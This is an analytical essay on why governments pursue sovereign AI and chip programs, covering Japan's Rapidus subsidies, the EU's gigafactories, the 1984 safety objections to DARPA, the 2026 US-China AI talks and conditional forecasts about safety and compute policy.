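Japan's AI Promotion Act came fully into force on 1 September 2025. The Act lets the government plan and support research, ask companies for information, issue guidance and publicize noncompliance, but the government cannot fine private companies. That December the cabinet adopted the first national AI basic plan under the Act, with the aim of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

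Japan's social goals for AI closely resemble those of the Fifth Generation planners. In an essay for Asia Times, Jan Krikke describes Society 5.0, the vision Japan adopted in 2016, as a plan to use data, AI and robots against problems such as an aging population, labor shortages and rural decline. An earlier national AI strategy concentrated on productivity, health care and transport. The planners of 1981 also wanted computers to raise productivity and help look after old people, but they budgeted for a parallel machine. Spending may differ from the stated goals today too, because the largest sums are for chips.

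In November 2024 Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba announced more than 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) of public support for AI and chips by 2030. By the spring of 2025 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), MITI's successor, had approved about 1.7 trillion yen for one company, Rapidus, some of it before Ishiba's announcement. Rapidus is building a factory in Hokkaido to make the most advanced chips, using technology from IBM. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and NEC, founded it in 2022 with a combined 7.3 billion yen, less than half a percent of what METI later approved. Eight companies also lent staff to the Fifth Generation project but did not fund it.

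The founders' small contribution suggests that they doubted Rapidus would make money soon, or expected the state to pay. Either way, it weakens the idea that METI was giving industry what it had asked for. METI had already promised up to 1.2 trillion yen to Taiwan's TSMC for factories in Kumamoto. A ministry that mainly wanted to strengthen Japanese companies would have less reason to pay a foreign one, although Sony and the Toyota supplier Denso own part of the Kumamoto business and need its chips. If METI mainly wanted chips made in Japan in case of a crisis around Taiwan, it would support both Rapidus and TSMC. Insurance therefore ranks first for Japan, with support for industry second.

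Japan's public AI computers still depend on Nvidia. ABCI 3.0, which opened in January 2025, has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips. Its operator, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, in 2001 absorbed the Electro-Technical Laboratory, where Fuchi had worked. METI has also paid for computing time for Japanese companies that train their own models, through the GENIAC program, which began in 2024. These companies, including Preferred Networks and Sakana AI, use standard chips and methods.

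MITI backed an unusual design that few people outside the project wanted, while METI is backing Rapidus, which plans to make chips to other companies' designs. If Rapidus fails, it will probably be because of poor production or a lack of customers, and METI will find it harder to claim afterward that the project was basic research.

### What sovereign AI means in each case

The table ranks the five goals for the three governments. The rankings are less certain than those for the United States and China, because Europe, Britain and Japan have faced fewer choices that forced them to give something up.

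| Operative goal | European Union | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for domestic industry | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Insurance against denied supply | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| The sponsor's own budget and mission | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Prestige or institution building | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A lead over a rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A useful test of control is whether a state could keep using its AI systems if a foreign supplier or government objected. The gigafactories would pass for as long as their chips lasted, but Europe would need foreign approval to replace those chips or add more. Japan is the only one of the three spending heavily on the chips themselves, and it relies on American and Taiwanese companies for this. Britain's largest planned sites would mostly fail, because American companies own the chips or rent the capacity.

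A government's wish to take part in international decisions can conflict with its wish for control. In June 2026 the Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU, joining an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply of chips and other AI technology (EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026)). That month EuroHPC listed Pax Silica among the agreements that could make companies from outside the EU eligible to bid for the gigafactories. If the Commission mainly feared that the United States would cut it off, it would have a reason to keep some distance from such a group. It may equally have decided that, with no European chips to buy before the 2030s, joining was the easiest way to protect its supply.

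Both explanations fit what the Commission has done so far. The second phase of the gigafactories, when the builders will choose chips again, should help to distinguish them. If the Commission uses the next budget to pay for European chips that cost more or perform worse, insurance would move ahead of support for industry in the ranking of Europe's objectives.

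## Forecasting what states will do about safety and compute

An observer who has ranked a government's likely goals can ask what each goal would lead it to do next. For AI, the most important choices are how strictly governments test and limit dangerous systems and who gets the compute to build them. Any such forecast is less certain than the ranking it is based on, because a ministry may choose a poor way to pursue its goal.

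### What each goal should lead a state to do

The table gives the behavior to expect from a state that pursued only one goal. The last row covers safety, because governments often announce it as a goal and some may mean it.

| Goal | Safety testing | Binding rules | International agreements | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lead over a rival | Tests its own and its rival's models, and keeps the results secret | Few if it is ahead, but limits on the strongest models if it is behind | Talks and hotlines, with limits only if it can check the rival | Builds at home and denies the rival the best chips, including rented ones |
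| Support for domestic industry | Voluntary tests that reassure customers | Light, late and predictable | Shared standards that open markets | Subsidizes data centers and sells chips widely |
| The sponsor's own budget and mission | A permanent testing body under the sponsor | Rules that the sponsor administers | Regular dialogues that the sponsor leads | Licensing powers, and facilities that the sponsor runs |
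| Prestige or institution building | Published tests and shared methods | Principles for other countries to copy | Summits and joint declarations | A well-known public machine, open to foreign researchers |
| Insurance against denied supply | Checks of foreign chips and models for hidden access | Purchasing rules that favor domestic suppliers | Guarantees of supply, but no intrusive inspections | Builds at home even at a higher cost, and may limit imports |
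| Safety (announced goal) | Tests that can delay its own companies | Limits on its own strongest models | Checks that it also accepts at home | Tracks large data centers, whoever owns them |

A state that wants a lead over a rival is hurt by any rule that slows its own companies. It still has a reason to test models, because it needs to know what its own models and its rival's can do. The state that is ahead will resist limits on the strongest models, while the state that is behind may welcome them because they would hold back the leader. Two racing states can therefore take opposite sides in a debate about global rules.

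A state that wants to support its industry would like safety tests that reassure customers without delaying products. It can accept binding rules if they take effect late and on fixed dates, so that companies can plan. It would usually allow chip sales to anyone who pays, but its chipmakers and AI developers may disagree about this, since a chip sold to Alibaba helps a competitor of OpenAI.

A ministry protecting its own mission cares more about who administers the rules than about how strict they are. It would want its own testing institute, licensing office or regular dialogue with foreign officials, and would resist giving any of these to another department or an international body.

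Prestige depends on foreigners seeing the work, so a government that wanted prestige would publish its test methods, host meetings and sign declarations. It would not worry much about whether anyone could enforce the declarations.

A state trying to protect its supply of computing hardware fears that a supplier will cut it off, or will monitor and disable what it has sold. Such a state would sign agreements that guaranteed supply but would distrust inspections. India behaved this way in the 1980s, when it refused to let Americans operate its Cray supercomputer or inspect it without notice.

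A state that put safety first would hold back its own companies' models when they did badly in tests, and would open its own data centers to the checks it asked of other states. A state with one of the other goals would have little reason to do either, so these acts would be much better evidence that safety comes first than a testing institute, which is compatible with every goal in the table.

### The safety objections of 1984

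The 1980s programs offer little evidence about safety policy because their sponsors had almost no such policy. The best case comes from the American program, Strategic Computing. In 1984 Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman set out objections to it on behalf of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which American computer scientists had founded out of concern about nuclear war. Ornstein knew DARPA's work because he had helped to build the ARPANET.

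Critics of DARPA's plans argued that a computer system can act inappropriately in situations its designers did not anticipate. War produces many such situations, and engineers cannot test for them all in advance. The critics said that adding AI would not remove this limit, even in the best system DARPA could hope to build, so the military should not rely on such systems for decisions where a mistake could be devastating.

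DARPA kept all three military applications in the program. It later ended two of them, but nothing in the historians' account suggests that the critics influenced either decision. From 1988 it paid for an experiment in revising the nuclear war plan faster, which was close to what the critics feared. DARPA had a reasonable defense, since it was building demonstrations and the armed services would decide what to use.

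This response does not help to distinguish Kahn's wish for a research base from Cooper's wish for military systems, because either man would have lost the applications that had persuaded Congress to fund the program if he had accepted the objection. The case suggests that a sponsor is unlikely to act on a safety objection that threatens what the sponsor promised its funders when the critics control none of its money. This is only one case, though, and the critics were outsiders, whereas the United States and Britain now have testing institutes inside the government.

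The Pentagon also neglected more ordinary work on reliability. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, report that its weapons systems used 400 programming languages and variants, and that software problems led to overruns, delays and canceled programs. The budget of the office that promoted Ada, a standard language, peaked at $7 million, while DARPA spent an average of about $100 million a year on Strategic Computing.

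### What Washington wrongly called strategic

Ding and Dafoe wanted to know which technologies deserve attention from the top of a government. They proposed a formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

The formula multiplies importance, externality and nationalization, so a technology that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Importance is a technology's economic or military value. An externality is a cost or benefit to the country that the company or military service making the decision does not take into account. Nationalization is how far that cost or benefit falls on one country and not on its rivals. Machine guns, for example, are important but not strategic, because almost any country can make or buy them.

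"The Logic of Strategic Assets" describes three kinds of externality. Early leaders in aircraft engines are hard to catch, so companies and countries that start late may never invest enough. Railroads helped many industries that did not pay for them. In the First World War, nitrates came mostly from Chile, and the British blockade cut Germany off from them.

Ding and Dafoe used the American rivalry with Japan in the late 1980s and early 1990s as their test case. In that period, government bodies, academics and industry groups published dozens of lists of critical technologies, and Ding and Dafoe found that officials often applied the label "strategic" too broadly. A 1986 Commerce Department report warned of a $2.6 billion trade deficit in "high-tech" industries, a category that included scales and cash registers. When economists counted high-tech products instead of whole industries, a deficit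 of $17 billion for 1985 to 1988 became a surplus of $3.5 billion. Four influential reports listed biotechnology as critical without assessing whether it already had enough federal money.

The limits on machine tools did more harm. In 1986 the United States negotiated five-year limits on imports of all machine tools, although Japan dominated only some types, such as grinders for ceramics. The limits also held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that could have reduced American dependence on Japan.

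Officials also missed some strategic products. In November 1988 the clothing company Avtex announced it was closing. It was the only producer of a rayon fiber used in American missiles and rockets, and certifying a substitute would have taken longer than the remaining supply would last. The government and the aerospace industry had to negotiate a deal to keep it open. Software was the other large omission, partly because the armed services resisted common standards.

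American officials did better with supercomputers, which they protected more actively than steel. Supercomputer makers learned from each generation how to build the next, while any country could master standard steelmaking. By 1993 American companies had 85 percent of the European public-sector market for supercomputers.

Ding and Dafoe used their own formula to decide what counted as a mistake, so the case cannot show that the formula is right, and they say it only illustrates their theory. Their examples still support two cautions about forecasting. Officials tend to protect products that look advanced and overlook the dull inputs those products depend on. They can also pursue a goal sincerely but protect the wrong thing, so an act that doesn't suit a goal may be a mistake rather than evidence of a different goal. An analyst should therefore keep likelihood ratios closer to 1.

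Washington restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022 but did not write a rule against renting the same chips abroad until November 2026. The delay is not proof that Washington did not want a lead, since officials may have concentrated on physical chips, which they could see.

Writing before those controls, Ding and Dafoe thought that AI's main strategic importance lay in its effects across the economy and that officials focused too much on hardware supply. They also saw a conflict in controlling chipmaking equipment. American companies' share of about half the world market gave the US government leverage over China, but refusing to sell could shift business to European and Japanese competitors. A state that wants both a lead over its rivals and strong companies will therefore keep changing its controls, as the United States has done.

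### The US-China talks of 2026

The first round of the new US-China AI dialogue took place within trade negotiations. On 24 September, while Xi Jinping was in Washington for a state visit, China's commerce ministry said the dialogue had been part of the eighth round of economic consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel in the meetings before the summit.

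*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments. The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese announcement called it AI. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

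Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time the accounts differed on more than vocabulary.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Name of the technology (September) | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |
| Global rules (November) | Trump opposed them | Xi called for coordination against safety risks |
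| Military AI (November) | The leaders agreed that humans must always be involved | Xi said AI must always remain under human control, with no mention of an agreement on military use |

The claim about military AI came from Bessent, in a television interview the day after the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement as meaning that humans would be involved in "any military decisions", and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much weaker, since a commander could approve an operation and leave software to choose the targets.

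Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, contains neither version. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The only basis AsiaOne gives for the agreement is Bessent's interview.

The leaders could produce a joint text when they wanted one. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents issued a declaration the same day. It reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war but contained no arms-control commitments.

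American officials had earlier also claimed more than China confirmed. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed on nuclear questions concerning Iran and North Korea after their May meeting, but Chinese statements did not affirm either agreement.

The interview is weak evidence that the leaders made a specific agreement on military AI. As a rough illustration, suppose an observer starts at even odds that they did. If they did, Bessent would very probably announce it (0.9), and China might leave it out of its account (0.4). If they did not, he might still describe a general exchange as an agreement (0.4), and China would almost certainly not mention one (0.95). Multiplying each pair by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.18 and 0.19, so the odds stay about even.

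### What the talks reveal about goals

The dialogue and the channel are compatible with every row of the table. They require little of the states involved and commit none of them to a limit, and a state that wants a lead has as much reason as any other to avoid an accidental war.

The American record is more revealing. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Bessent said afterward that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. A government that put industry first would also have opposed global rules, but it would have had less reason to cut off paying customers. The events therefore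 suggest that the United States puts a lead over its rival ahead of industry, in line with its ranking.

They also fit the idea that the Treasury, which led the channel and helped write the chip rule, wanted a mission. The Treasury may have had the job simply because the trade talks were already under way. If the dialogue moved to the Defense Department or to CAISI, where officials know more about weapons or model testing, that would be evidence against the idea that Bessent wanted to keep it.

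Xi's call for human control is harder to interpret. A government might make it because it sincerely feared the technology, wanted to look like a responsible power, or was behind in a race and hoped to slow the leader. A speech requires no sacrifice, so it doesn't show which motive applies. Chinese limits on Chinese models would be better evidence, especially if Beijing accepted foreign checks on those limits. Beijing's main goal, insurance against being denied supply, played no visible part in the talks on AI safety, although Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders" for the H200.

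The most promising item is an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, which neither side has yet carried out in public. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to make such an exchange, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A racing state would lose little by sharing general methods but a good deal by sharing results on its own unreleased models, because those results would show a rival how strong the models were.

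### Six conditional forecasts

The probabilities below are judgments that combine the table with the earlier rankings. Each applies only if its condition is met.

| Condition | Forecast | Probability | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump and Xi meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 they have published no joint text that both limits AI and provides a way to check compliance | 95% | A text with a specific limit and a method of checking it |
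| The US-China AI dialogue continues through 2027 | By 31 December 2027 neither government has delayed one of its own companies' models because of it | 90% | A delay or restriction that either government attributes to the dialogue |
| Congress does not ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China | By 30 June 2027 Washington has still not licensed any for Chinese buyers | 75% | One such license |
| Washington refuses most licenses for data centers that serve Chinese companies, and H200s are still on offer | By 31 August 2027 Beijing has approved imports of fewer than 200,000 H200-class chips | 65% | Reliable reports of larger approvals |
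| Technical standards for the EU's AI Act are still unfinished on 30 June 2027 | The Commission proposes another delay, or narrower high-risk duties, before 2 December 2027 | 55% | The duties take effect on that date with no such proposal |
| AI companies keep giving Britain's AI Security Institute voluntary access | By 31 December 2027 Britain has no law requiring companies to submit models for testing before release | 85% | An act of Parliament with that requirement |

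The forecasts about Miami and the dialogue follow from almost every goal except safety, so an observer will learn little about which goal matters most if they come true. If either forecast fails, the observer would have to take safety much more seriously as a real goal of both governments.

The forecast about Blackwell chips tests whether Washington cares more about keeping its lead than about selling chips. It is uncertain because Trump has already allowed H200 sales to China and may want something to trade with Beijing. The import forecast tests whether Beijing wants insurance or is rushing to AGI. It is the most informative of the six because the two goals call for opposite choices. Its probability is fairly low because Beijing could let chips in for a year or two and still protect Huawei.

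The main reason to expect another delay in Europe is the desire to support industry, but the EU's legislators chose fixed dates partly to make further delay harder. In Britain, ministers might lose the goodwill of foreign companies and of Washington, which they have worked to keep, if they passed a testing law. A serious accident involving AI could prove any of these forecasts wrong, except perhaps the Miami one, because little time remains for events to change its outcome.

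### The cost of misreading a rival

Bessent said the US-China dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The American alarm over Japan in 1983 was such a misunderstanding, but it did fairly little harm. DARPA's billion dollars paid for parallel computers and useful logistics software, and the misunderstanding did not escalate because MITI did not enlarge its own program in response.

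A misreading could do more damage today than in the 1980s because one side's precautions directly affect the other. If American officials believe China is racing to AGI, they restrict its access to chips. That gives China a stronger reason to spend heavily on its own chip industry, whether or not it was racing, and American officials may take the spending as proof that it was. But the spending is weak evidence of a race, because China would also spend this way if it wanted only insurance.

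A simple calculation shows why the feedback matters. Suppose a state loses 1 unit by running a national program. If its rival is racing, the state loses 1 more through accidents or conflict with a program, and 5 without one. If the rival has a 0.3 chance of racing, the expected loss is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 from waiting and 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3 from starting a program, so the program looks worthwhile.

Now suppose that the program frightens the rival and raises the chance of a race to 0.6. The expected cost becomes 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, so waiting is better. With these numbers, the program is worse than waiting if it pushes the chance of a race above 0.5. The figures are invented, and a government that thought being unprepared would cost 10 instead of 5 would start the program whether or not it frightened the rival. But a government that ignores the rival's reaction will start programs too readily.

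A state could also respond to a rival's AI program by threatening to sabotage it. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario in which countries slow each other's AI development this way, but they doubt it would be stable unless each side could see a great deal of the other's work. Without that visibility, a country might attack a project it had misjudged, and no incident channel could fully repair the mistake. They rate the risk of war as high both in this scenario and in the one where the US government runs a national project to win control of AI.

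A government that always assumes its rival is harmless will sometimes be wrong. Before starting a large program, it should take cheap steps that help it avoid both overestimating and underestimating the rival, such as finding out what the rival's companies are training and how much compute they have.

### Private money and working AI

The strongest reason to doubt these forecasts is that the 1980s were very different. MITI and DARPA paid for research that few companies wanted, and the reasoning machines mostly disappointed. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, far more than governments do, and AI works. A government that sees a rival gaining from AI can't drop the subject as easily as China's experts dropped the intelligent computer.

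The objection defeats some inferences. A small state budget no longer suggests that a government cares little about a technology, because a state whose companies are already racing can pursue a lead by leaving them alone. Asking whether companies will share the cost is still useful for Europe's gigafactories and Japan's Rapidus, but it is nearly useless for the strongest American models, which their developers fund themselves. Past sponsors' modest ambitions may also be a poor guide to what governments will want, because a lead is worth more when the technology works. Governments that now give a lead low priority may come to value it more.

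Barnett and Scher expect governments to get more involved in AI as it becomes important to armies and economies, and they know of no credible account of how Washington's light-touch approach could last. If they are right, the current rankings will soon be out of date.

Evidence from export controls carries over best from the 1980s to AI. Private companies made supercomputers then too, but when Cray wanted to sell to India, the US government decided whether it could, and the Indian government decided what to build in response. Officials have the same powers over Nvidia's chips. When they decide on an export license or import approval, someone still loses sales or computing power, so these decisions remain good evidence of what the officials want.

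Asking which body made a choice is also still useful, and private money makes it more so. Britain's Alvey Programme may now be a better model than the Fifth Generation, because companies that know the technology can shape the policy of officials who do not. If so, an observer of American policy should give more weight to what Nvidia, OpenAI and their competitors want, and expect policy to change when they disagree with one another. For example, the Commerce Department's November rule on rented chips came four days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned, when the company was probably less able to resist it.

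The lesson of 1984 is the least certain. DARPA could disregard its critics with little consequence because its machines were never used to run a war. A government whose agencies depend on AI would suffer directly when the systems failed, and might listen to critics sooner. It might also find the systems too useful to restrict, and the Pentagon's refusal to accept Anthropic's limits on military use is some evidence for that.
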